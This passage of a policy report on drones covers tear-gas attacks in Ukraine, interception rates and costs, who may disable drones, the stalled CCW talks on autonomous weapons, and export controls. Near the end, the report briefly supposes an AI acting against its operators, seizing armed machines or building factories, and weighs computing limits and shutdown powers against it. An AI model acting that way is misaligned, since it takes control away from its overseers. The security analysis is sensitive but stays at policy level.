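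The traces on the drone's frame are weak evidence by themselves, because the drone could have picked them up from the ground. Soil about 15 metres from one grenade also contained a little of the agent. The grenades and the matching testimony are stronger evidence. Ukraine supplied the samples, but the OPCW team checked how the Ukrainians had handled them, verified the digital files and interviewed six people.

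None of the three reports identified the attacker. According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*, the OPCW said its task "was never to look at where the grenades came from", but only to determine whether they had been at the front. RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* nevertheless interpreted the first report as implicating Russia.

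In July 2025, two Dutch intelligence agencies and Germany's foreign intelligence service said that Russia was using a choking agent from the First World War, which can kill in enclosed spaces, as well as the riot-control agent. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) says that using both chemicals is standard practice and has the support of the Russian military leadership, and that Russia is recruiting scientists for its chemical weapons programme. The announcement did not include the underlying evidence, and the OPCW's findings concern only the riot-control agent.

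In November 2026 Ukraine sent OPCW members a 79-page report on a tear-gas attack in September 2024. It was the first investigation to link the tear gas to the Russian military, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026). The investigators had found a video of a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops, posted on a pro-Russian Telegram channel. Russia's envoy replied that the post was a fabrication from a defunct channel, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026). Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop, but they still listed identifying the perpetrators as a next step, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026).

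Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. TASS's *Russia to study OPCW report on alleged detection of toxic substances* reports that Russia's mission to the OPCW accused the organisation of ignoring Russian evidence. The mission also argued that technical assistance does not allow the OPCW to question witnesses or investigate. That is hard to reconcile with a later Russian request, reported in November 2026 by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, for a visit under the same paragraph of the treaty to look into alleged Ukrainian use. If the OPCW goes, it could test Russia's accusations in the same way.

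Someone very likely used drones to drop tear gas at the front. The evidence that Russia did so repeatedly is also strong, since it includes a Russian officer's claim and Ukrainian and allied investigations. The number of attacks is much less certain because the count comes only from Ukraine. Ukraine counted more than 9,000 by mid-2025 and more than 14,000 by November 2026, including some that may not have involved drones.

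By July 2025 Ukrainian authorities had recorded at least three deaths and more than 2,500 people injured with symptoms of exposure, according to Polskie Radio. That is about one recorded death for every 3,000 attacks. The true toll is higher because the gas drives soldiers out of cover, where conventional weapons kill them. The Dutch ministry says far more people have fallen victim in this way than to the chemicals themselves, but gives no figure.

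### Toxic and explosive payloads compared

Explosive drones are far more likely to kill someone than drones carrying toxic chemicals. The lowest estimate of Russian production cited earlier is 1.2 million drones a year, or about 23,000 a week, which is more than all the chemical attacks Ukraine has counted in nearly five years. Drones have still made low-level chemical attacks easier to repeat. A pilot can drop one grenade at a time on a particular trench, which may be useful to an army that wants to deny the attacks. The attacks in Ukraine did not require a swarm or software that chooses targets.

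The potential scale is harder to compare. Three deaths in 9,000 attacks does not indicate what a lethal agent could do, because tear gas is not designed to kill. At Halabja, a state with a chemical arsenal killed thousands in one attack, and no drone attack with explosives has come close to that toll. But explosive drones in Sudan killed well over a thousand civilians in less than a year. If Kallenborn is right to rank large autonomous swarms alongside chemical weapons, an attacker able to launch one would have little need to add a chemical payload.

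For a small group, explosives have an even greater advantage over toxic payloads. To use a toxic agent, the group would have to obtain it, keep its members safe from it and avoid detection for longer, all before facing the usual problems of a drone attack. Extra steps lower the chance that the whole plan works, as in the invented five-step example. A group that wanted panic more than deaths might still choose a toxic agent.

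People fear poison out of proportion to the number it kills. Many of the thousands who went to hospital after the Tokyo attack had little or no sign of poisoning, and they took up time that the worst cases needed. An explosion leaves less doubt about who is hurt. A toxic drone attack could therefore overwhelm hospitals even if it killed few people, and a false rumour of an attack could do the same.

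Chemical weapons can also draw other countries into a war. The United States launched missiles at Syria in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018, both times after chemical attacks that killed dozens of civilians. Years of conventional bombing, which killed many more, had not provoked the same response. Russia has faced milder consequences for using tear gas. It has been sanctioned and condemned, and in November 2026 it failed for the fourth time running to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported. Russia's nuclear weapons and the low death toll from tear gas probably explain much of the difference. The milder response could still encourage other governments to think that small chemical attacks carry little risk of punishment, which is the lowering of the threshold that the Dutch defence minister warned about.

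For now, toxic payloads add modestly to the danger from drones, and mainly in the hands of states. Failed plots would be the best evidence of how much drones could help terrorists use such payloads. If police began to find groups that had made a working agent and lacked only a way to deliver it, delivery would be the main obstacle, and cheap drones would matter much more than they appear to now. Plots that collapse before anyone has an agent suggest that the main obstacle is making one, which drones do not help with.

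Among states, the comparison would change if the OPCW confirmed that drones had delivered a lethal agent, even in an attack that killed few people, or if inspectors found stocks of chemical munitions designed for drones. It would also change if armies in other wars began using tear gas as it has been used in Ukraine, because that would suggest that the taboo was failing and that Ukraine was not an exception.

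## Whether cities can be defended against drones

The harm a drone swarm can do depends on how many of its drones reach their targets. Kallenborn had almost no data on this when he made his argument from scale. The wars in Ukraine and the Gulf have since supplied plenty, but mostly about large drones that fly long distances to fixed targets. There is much less evidence about the small drones that seek out people, which are more relevant to fears of a massacre in a city.

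### What each defence does and costs

Defenders first have to detect the drones. They use radars, cameras, microphones and radio receivers, with software that combines the signals into one picture. Such a network is expensive to build and staff, but it costs about the same whether ten drones come or a thousand. Small drones that fly low are the hardest to find because they look like birds on radar.

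Jamming drowns out the radio signals that carry a pilot's commands or give a drone its position. One jammer can affect many drones at almost no cost per drone, though it may also disturb nearby aircraft and phones. Choussat, in *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, calls jamming the most important anti-drone tool of the war in Ukraine. But it does much less against a drone whose software can navigate and choose a target without radio signals. Autonomy therefore weakens the cheapest defence and also means that the supply of pilots no longer limits an attack.

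Interceptor drones ram an attacking drone or explode beside it. Those used in Ukraine typically cost $2,000 to $4,000, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. Ukrainian officials say the country made more than 100,000 of them in 2025, and deliveries approached 950 a day that December.

Guns are cheap to fire but have a short range, so a city needs many of them, each with a crew, and bullets that miss can fall on the city. Missiles reach much farther but cost much more. Each Patriot, an American missile that several Gulf states use, costs about $4 million.

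Directed-energy weapons use electricity in place of ammunition. Lasers burn a drone, and microwave weapons overload its electronics. Britain's defence ministry says a shot from its DragonFire laser costs under £10, but that excludes the price of the laser itself. Armies still have few laser weapons. Fog weakens the beam, and buildings block it.

Ukraine has also hung nets over miles of road. Nets need no ammunition and work whether or not a drone has a pilot, but they protect only what lies beneath them, and they need repeated repair.

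### Interception rates in Ukraine, the Gulf and Russia

Most of the figures concern the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies long distances and explodes on its target. Russia makes its own versions, including a faster one with a jet engine, and launches cheaper drones and decoys alongside them.

| Place and dates | Type of drone | Launched or detected | Stopped | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
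| United Arab Emirates, February 28 to March 3, 2026 | Iranian drones | 812 | 755 | 93% |
| Ukraine, November 22 to 28, 2026 | Jet Shaheds | 1,126 | 871 | 77% |
| Ukraine, same week | Ordinary Shaheds, cheaper drones and decoys | About 780 | About 710 | 91% |
| Ukraine, same week | All of these | Just over 1,900 | Almost 1,600 | 83% |

The first row comes from the UAE's defence ministry, as reported by Reuters (2026). The other rows come from Ukraine's General Staff, and h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) reports them most fully.

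In Ukraine, the type of drone seems to have mattered more than the number. The interception rate fell during 2025, then rose from 80.2 percent in December to 90 percent in March 2026, even as Russia broke its record for air attacks (Kossov, 2026: *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) attributes much of the rise to interceptor drones, which flew nearly 55 percent more sorties in March than in February.

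Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of all drones that Ukraine stopped fell. Ukrainian crews adapted, and at the end of September the air force reported stopping a record 84 percent of jets, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones*. Two months later the weekly figure was 77 percent. That week, 255 jets got through, compared with only about 70 drones of other types, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). Jets made up about 59 percent of the launches but 78 percent of the drones that got through.

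These rates need some caution. Ukraine's armed forces want to look effective, and outsiders cannot check most of their claims. "Stopped" includes drones that jamming sent off course, which can still crash into houses. The 91 percent also includes decoys, so the rate for armed drones alone may differ. Official counts don't always match. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 4,455 ordinary Shaheds, cheaper drones and decoys, plus 2,688 jets. Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* gives a total that matches neither number, perhaps because it covers different types.

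The UAE published detailed numbers for the first ten days of the war and then shared less, according to Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026). The government may have been protecting military secrets, or its results may have got worse. Its first claims about ballistic missiles amounted to a 100 percent success rate, which the defence publisher Janes notes is unprecedented. The drone figures are easier to believe because the government admitted that 57 drones had fallen inside the country.

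Even with a high interception rate, attacks can do a lot of damage. By the end of August, Iran and its allied militias had claimed over 115 damaging drone or missile strikes on a total of 26 bases and other sites with US equipment, according to an Associated Press count in Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026).

Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for Russia because its defence ministry announces how many Ukrainian drones it has shot down but not how many Ukraine launched. Some attacks clearly succeed. For example, h.ua reported that Ukrainian forces hit a synthetic rubber plant in the Tula region in late November 2026.

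The wars also give a rough idea of how many people such drones kill. By March 1, Iran had launched 541 drones at the UAE, and 35 fell inside the country. The attacks, which included missiles, killed three people, according to Butterworth-Hayes. Russian strikes of every kind killed 534 civilians in Ukraine in October 2026, when Ukraine stopped more than 7,000 Shaheds, cheaper drones and decoys. At that rate, deaths would reach the thousands within a few months, but each drone kills very few people on average. Many of these drones attack bases, power stations and oil sites, so the average could be much higher for small drones sent after people.

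### When an expensive shot is worth firing

Arab News' *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?* puts the cost of a Shahed at roughly $20,000 to $50,000, so a $4 million Patriot missile costs 80 to 200 times as much as the drone it destroys. Analysts cited in Middle East Eye's *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences* estimate that each interception in the Gulf cost about 20 times as much as the drone. This ratio is presumably lower because defenders often used something cheaper than a Patriot.

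Interceptor drones reverse the comparison. If an interceptor costs C dollars and succeeds with probability p, destroying one attacker costs C/p on average. Ukrainian officials put the success rate above 60 percent. At 60 percent, a $3,000 interceptor gives

$3,000 / 0.6 = $5,000

for each drone destroyed, or about a seventh of the price of a $35,000 Shahed. Even if only one interceptor in five hit a faster jet, the cost would be $15,000. Jets are a problem because they are hard to catch, and much less because of what the interceptors cost.

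A small explosive drone, however, costs $500 according to Choussat, so a defender who spent $5,000 to stop each one would spend ten times as much as the attacker. None of these sums includes the cost of radars, crews or interceptors stationed in places that are never attacked.

A defender also has to consider what the drone would destroy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone has a 50 percent chance of wrecking equipment at a power station, and that the repairs and the blackout would cost $10 million. The expected loss is $5 million, which is more than the price of a Patriot missile, so firing one is worthwhile if nothing cheaper can stop the drone. If the same drone is heading for an empty field, it isn't worth spending anything to shoot it down. If it is heading for a full stadium, hardly anyone would let the price of the missile decide whether to fire.

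Defenders may run out of interceptors before they run out of money. An interceptor fired at a drone cannot be used against a later ballistic missile, and CSIS considers depleting defenders' interceptors part of the purpose of Iran's campaign.

### Protecting a site and protecting a city

Choussat accepts that nets and energy weapons can protect a particular place, but argues that it will be difficult to protect a whole city with them. Buildings block the defenders' view, a missed shot may hit somebody's home, and residents have to move about in the open. Defenders also have to install most of this equipment in advance, which gives an attacker time to study it.

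Ukraine's experience counts against the broadest version of this claim. Its forces stop most long-range drones across a large country, not just at a few sites. But those drones usually spend a long time over open country, where crews can intercept them. Choussat's argument is about small drones already inside a city, and the evidence on those is poor. Ukraine's defence ministry reports that its forces stopped more than 43,000 small battlefield drones in October, but does not say how many Russia launched. Estimates of Russian output in 2025 ranged from 1.2 million to about 4 million drones, so 43,000 would be between an eighth and two-fifths of a month's production. Russia probably makes more now, so the share may be even lower.

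Defence is improving as well. CSIS expects onboard AI to help interceptors recognise targets, divide the work and keep flying under jamming. Software that lets an attacking drone fly without a pilot can do the same for an interceptor, so defenders would not need thousands of pilots to counter thousands of drones. Their software also has a somewhat easier task, since telling a drone from a bird or a friendly aircraft is easier than telling a soldier from a farmer. Defenders still make mistakes, however, as when Kuwait's air defences accidentally shot down three American F-15E fighters during the first week of Iran's attacks.

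An attacker can choose which city to strike, so a government has to protect them all. Suppose a country wants to be able to stop 1,000 drones in each of its 100 largest cities. If each interceptor has a 60 percent chance of stopping a drone, each city needs about 1,700 interceptors, and the country needs about 170,000. At $3,000 each, they would cost roughly $500 million, which a rich country could easily afford. It would be much harder to keep trained crews and working sensors ready in 100 cities for an attack that might never come. The success rate may also be lower than 60 percent, because that figure comes from a war in which crews practise on real targets every night.

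Police can also look for attackers before they launch anything. In June 2026 the FBI said it had disrupted a plot against a cage-fighting show at the White House. *8 men indicted in planned drone and sniper attack on White House* (Smyth, 2026) reports that eight men now face conspiracy charges over the planned attack. The indictment alleges that they began collecting money, guns, explosives and drones in May. If the allegations are true, the case supports the sceptics' view that a group exposes itself as it grows and gathers equipment, although law enforcement learned of the threat only on June 10, four days before the event.

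States are better than terrorist cells at hiding their preparations. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones launched from inside Russia. Ukraine said the planning had taken about 18 months, and Russia's security services, though vigilant, failed to stop the attack. Early detection is therefore a stronger defence against a terrorist cell than against a state, and controls on components might provide further warning.

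### Who may stop a drone in peacetime

An American police officer who shoots at a drone could be committing a crime, because federal law protects aircraft, including drones. Jamming a drone or taking control of it can also break laws on communications and computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes the exceptions Congress has made. In 2018, Congress let the Justice and Homeland Security departments act against drones that threatened certain protected sites. The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 widened those powers and extended similar ones to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison officers who complete federal training.

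Under an interim rule of July 2026, officers who only want to detect drones can take an online course, but those who want to disable them must spend two weeks at an FBI centre in Alabama, unless they work only in prisons. They must also judge that a threat is credible, keep the response in proportion and notify the Federal Aviation Administration within five minutes of activating their equipment. The local powers end on December 31, 2031 unless Congress renews them, according to the FCC, which regulates American radio use.

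By July 1, the centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with thousands of police forces. *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in October, 29 governors asked for more training. *DOJ greenlights drone-detection tactics for law enforcement* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a Justice Department opinion in late November cleared most detection tools under the surveillance laws but left the limits on disabling drones in place. Many American police forces can therefore look for drones, but few can stop them.

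The World Cup, which began on June 11, 2026, sped up much of this. The federal government gave states $250 million to protect the matches and that summer's celebrations of the country's 250th birthday. The head of the White House task force said that all 78 matches in the United States had equipment for disabling drones (ABC News, *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology*, 2026). The FBI detected more than 1,600 drones trying to enter the restricted zones and seized more than 700 (Putman, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*, 2026).

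That is useful practice at finding drones but a weak test of defence against an attack. The 35 drones that the FBI seized early on in Miami and Atlanta were recreational, and hobbyists who stray near a stadium are not trying to evade its defences.

The FBI decided not to shoot drones down during the World Cup because the wreckage could fall on a city, according to ABC News' *At World Cup stadiums, there will be zero tolerance for drones* (2026). Officers were instead to take control of a suspicious drone and land it, or jam its signals. Both methods usually rely on a radio link, so autonomy most weakens the defences that are safest for a crowd. If a drone has no such link, police might have to choose between letting it fly on and bringing it down over people.

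Disabling drones can also endanger aircraft and phone networks. Five US departments agreed in November 2026 on a joint process for evaluating counter-drone equipment, and officials had already completed a safety assessment of a military laser, according to Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026). CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, has asked the FCC to reconsider four decisions on counter-drone equipment, partly over the agency's interpretation of the jamming rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026).

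In Europe each country decides who may stop a drone. In October 2025, after drone sightings had shut Munich airport, the German cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police shoot drones down. The same month, Britain's defence secretary announced plans to let soldiers shoot them down near military bases. Private owners of stadiums or power stations generally have no such powers in Europe or the United States.

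### Results that would settle whether defence scales

If N drones attack and the defence stops a share p of them, the number that get through is

N × (1 − p)

A defence that stops 90 percent of drones lets ten through in an attack of 100 and 1,000 through in an attack of 10,000, so larger attacks do more harm even if the interception rate stays constant. To let only ten through, the defence would have to stop 99 percent of 1,000 drones or 99.9 percent of 10,000.

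The interception rate may also fall, because crews and interceptors can engage only a limited number of drones at once. Suppose a city can engage 500 drones in an hour and destroys 90 percent of them. If 500 come, 50 get through. If 1,000 come in the same hour, 550 get through, and the interception rate falls to 45 percent.

The wars have not properly tested whether cities can be defended against a swarm of thousands of drones. In late November Russia launched about 273 long-range drones a day across all of Ukraine, and on the heaviest day of the first week of March Iran launched 867 at several countries. No public test has involved a swarm that large, so nobody has demonstrated a defence against one.

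A convincing trial would use small drones that need no radio link, over an empty town built for military training. The attacking team would start with 100 drones in an hour and work up to several thousand, on several days and in different weather. It could change its drones between rounds, as Russia did when it switched to jet-powered ones. Outside observers would record how many drones got through, what each interception cost, what fell on the streets and how often the defenders fired at the wrong target.

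If a defense that a city could afford let through roughly the same number of drones when the attack grew tenfold, Choussat would be wrong about cities that prepared. If the interception rate collapsed beyond a certain number of drones, governments would want to know that number. A city that could stop 500 drones but not 5,000 would be fairly safe from a terrorist cell but still exposed to a state.

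## Whether law and supply controls can limit the weapons

Treaties, military rules and controls on parts apply to the people who build, sell and launch drones, so they act earlier than air defences, which target drones already in flight. In November 2026 governments had their best chance in years to start writing a treaty on autonomous weapons, but they put off the main decision until 2028.

### Five days in Geneva

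The CCW has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement. The members met in Geneva from November 16 for the convention's Seventh Review Conference. According to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the delegates had to decide whether to start negotiating new rules and whether those rules should be legally binding. Nobody expected them to finish a treaty that week.

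Experts had already done much of the groundwork. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument without deciding its legal nature, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argues that the report understates the group's progress but is a sufficient basis for negotiations. By then over 70 states were willing to negotiate from the group's work, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

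Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for machines that decide what to attack, and feared that the weapons would spread before diplomats could agree on anything. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot understand, predict or control.

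Counts of the treaty's supporters vary. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots says that 130 countries favour binding rules and about a dozen oppose them. The legal news site Jurist reported that the coalition's tally halfway through the conference was 98, including states that were merely open to negotiating. Both counts show a large majority in support, but a majority is not enough under a consensus rule.

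*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority made concessions. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a treaty, so his account is partisan, but it is the most detailed one.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", and a protocol or one or more "instruments" |
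| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", partly to codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase Guterres had used. Both had been removed by 3:30 on Saturday morning. The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

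The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". That is partly justified, since the experts previously had to list elements of an instrument and now have to write one. The seven countries had also proposed 2028 as their deadline, so the compromise will have caused little delay if every member later accepts a strong text as binding. But Russia or the United States can still block that final agreement, and neither has promised not to.

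### Why the military powers hold back

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against national defence interests. It has also used procedure to slow the talks. It blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference. Two years earlier, it had forced the members to hold their annual meeting informally by demanding limits on the role of observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

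The United States prefers voluntary norms. In 2023 it launched a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries have endorsed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives a simpler reason for both countries' reluctance: they are among the leading developers of these weapons and want fewer restrictions.

China has said for years that it would support a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, no person is involved at any stage of their use, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn to do things that people did not expect. China appears to mean that a weapon must have all five. If so, a drone that hunted people but had an off switch would remain legal.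 Such a ban would affect few armies, since few want a weapon they cannot switch off.

Ukraine's position is more mixed. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, said in 2023 that fully autonomous drones were a "logical and inevitable next step". Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and jamming often cuts the link between its pilots and their drones, so it has strong reasons to want weapons that need fewer soldiers and no link. Yet in September 2025 President Zelensky told the UN General Assembly that rules for AI in weapons were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. A country under attack can sincerely want such rules and still refuse to accept them before others do.

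Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, which Løvold thinks they must now do. Governments frustrated with the convention did this when they agreed to ban antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Supporters would also have enough votes in the UN General Assembly, where 166 countries backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it. But the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join the treaty.

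### Responsibility for a target nobody saw

International humanitarian law, the body of rules for armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Those who plan an attack must direct it only at military targets and do what they feasibly can to verify that the targets are military. They must call it off if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military gain. Most states have also joined a treaty that requires them to check whether each new weapon would be lawful before using it.

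Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that these rules fail when no person sees the target. Once jamming cuts a drone's link to its operators, they can be held responsible only for what they did before launch, and they may never learn what the drone saw or hit. In a swarm, the choice of target may also emerge from exchanges between many machines, but the law treats each attack as a person's decision. He thinks the experts' September report does not close this gap because it deals with human control before and during deployment and assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the systems.

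Lawyers on the other side reply that whoever deploys a weapon is responsible for the results, and for how carefully they judged the risk beforehand. For more than a century, artillery crews have fired at places they could not see. A commander who releases autonomous drones still chooses the area, the time and the kind of target, and a court can judge whether that choice was reasonable.

The reply works best for the worst crimes. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a conviction generally requires intent, but people count as intending a result if they know it will follow in the ordinary course of events. A commander who sent drones into a crowded town with instructions to attack everyone would easily meet that test. Accidents are harder to prosecute, whether a single incident like the Zaporizhzhia strike or an attack by a thousand drones whose shared software misclassifies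 a line of buses as a military convoy. If the commander knew only that such an accident might happen, a conviction would be much less likely. The state would still be responsible for violations by its armed forces, whatever any individual intended, but states seldom pay compensation for them.

The law against deliberate mass killing is limited more by weak enforcement than by gaps in the rules. China, Russia and the United States have not joined the International Criminal Court. The court can try nationals of non-member states for crimes committed on a member's territory, but only once it has them in custody. President Putin has remained free since it issued a warrant for his arrest in 2023.

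### The Pentagon's policy and Anthropic's refusal

American policy does not require a person to approve each target that an autonomous weapon attacks. A Pentagon directive, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them, though some defensive systems are exempt and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an emergency. Because the directive is a policy rather than a law, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

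In early 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, tried to set a stricter limit. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models were running on classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but that AI was not yet reliable enough to run them, and he offered to help with research to improve it. Pentagon officials answered that they had no plans for either use, and that a contractor should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

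Neither side gave way, and on February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk, a measure meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation made under a different law.

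Both arguments have some force. Elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how their armies fight. But a company that knows its product is unreliable has good reason not to sell it for a use in which mistakes kill people, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another company. It did so within hours, when OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work. OpenAI said the contract kept its models from directing autonomous weapons, but the published wording applies that limit only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it is no stricter than the directive.

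One company's refusal can therefore delay an army but is unlikely to stop it. Small drones also usually recognise targets with a small, specialised program, which an army can obtain without Anthropic or OpenAI. Large models matter more for writing that software, or for planning and coordinating an attack by many drones.

### What sanctions did to Russian drone production

Russia is the best test of supply controls because so many countries have tried to cut it off. Since 2022 the United States, the European Union, Japan and others have banned sales to Russia of the chips, navigation parts and engines that its drones use, and have blacklisted many of the middlemen. Ukrainian investigators still find recently made Western chips in the wreckage of these drones.

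The Kyiv School of Economics found that Russia imported only about 10 percent less of the goods it needed for the battlefield in the first ten months of 2023 than before the sanctions. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's main plant for Shahed-type drones made about 2,700 in 2023 and more than twice as many in the first nine months of 2024. By late November 2026, Russia was launching just over 1,900 long-range drones a week, including decoys.

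Sanctions did make the parts more expensive. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters raised the prices of restricted goods by 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9 percent for buyers elsewhere. If such goods made up half the cost of a drone (an invented share), each drone would cost about 44 percent more, and the same budget would buy about 30 percent fewer. That reduction would spare some people from being hit. But production was growing so fast that the loss didn't show in Russia's output, and nobody knows how many drones Russia would have built without sanctions.

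The same price rise would hardly affect a terrorist cell. Fifty drones at $500 each cost $25,000, and a 44 percent increase adds $11,000. Because sanctions raise the price of each drone, they cost bulk buyers the most.

### Controls on parts, explosives and computing

A supply control works better when one supplier dominates the market and wants the control to work. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which soon had to ration batteries to its customers. China also dominates the supply of magnets, so it could probably do more to slow the world's drone production than all Western sanctions combined. In 2023 it began requiring licences for some drones and parts and banned exports of any civilian drone for military use. Chinese parts still reach both Russia and Ukraine, so either China enforces these rules selectively or the trade is too big to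 police.

The main international agreements on sensitive exports, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, do little to limit these weapons. Both are voluntary, China belongs to neither, and their drone rules mostly cover aircraft larger than the hobby drones that armed groups adapt.

Controlling explosives is a more promising way to stop a small group than controlling drones. Millions of people have a good reason to buy a drone, but very few private buyers need explosives or large amounts of the chemicals used to make them, so sellers and police can investigate unusual purchases without too many false alarms. The European Union restricts public sales of some of these chemicals and requires sellers to report suspicious transactions. American law requires a licence or permit to buy explosives, but Congress let a programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists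 expire in July 2023. The controls are far from perfect, since the men accused of plotting to attack the cage-fighting show at the White House had allegedly begun to collect explosives. They also do little in Sudan or the Sahel, where armed groups already have military munitions.

Registration is a weaker control because someone planning a massacre will not comply. The United States requires owners to register most drones, and since 2024 it has enforced a rule that registered drones broadcast their identity and position. These rules still help police a little by letting them quickly rule out the lawful drones over a stadium and concentrate on the rest.

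Limits on computing affect large AI models much more than drones. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used to train and run these models. Software for finding targets needs far less computing power, as the small computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones suggest. Chip controls might slow a rival's progress toward automated industry. They matter most for an AI acting against its operators, which would need data centres to run on. These centres are large and few, so governments could require their owners to report what runs there and to be able to shut it down.

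| Measure | States | Small groups | An AI acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty or humanitarian law | Binds those that join, with weak enforcement | Little direct effect, but fewer weapons to buy or steal | Binds only the people and companies around it |
| Military policy and suppliers' terms | Can delay one army | Almost none | Could leave fewer armed machines to take over |
| Export controls and sanctions | Raise costs and cause delays | Almost none on small purchases | Could slow the building of factories |
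| Explosives rules | Almost none, since states make their own | Probably the most useful measure in peacetime | Some, if it has to buy through people |
| Drone registration | None | Helps police notice strangers | Little |
| Limits on computing | May slow the most advanced work | Little, since small computers are enough | Probably the most useful, if owners keep control |

These ratings are judgements, and those in the last column rest on no experience at all.

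### How a treaty between states could reach others

A treaty could limit terrorists' access to armed drone swarms even though terrorists do not sign treaties, because they often use weapons that states paid to develop. If armies bought swarms in bulk, a small group might get one from a depot, a corrupt officer or a friendly government instead of building and testing its own. A treaty that stopped states from building or transferring swarms would reduce that supply. It could also require members to make private production a crime, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

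A drone treaty would probably make ready-made swarms harder to get but do little about converted hobby drones. The landmine treaty had a similar effect. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and only about a dozen now do so or keep the right to. The legal trade has almost disappeared, even though the great powers did not join. Armed groups responded by making their own mines, which still kill and maim many civilians.

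Such a ban can also be fragile. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the landmine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. Software is also harder to contain than mines, because one stolen copy can supply any number of users. A treaty that Russia, China and the United States ignored would therefore leave the most valuable code exposed to theft.

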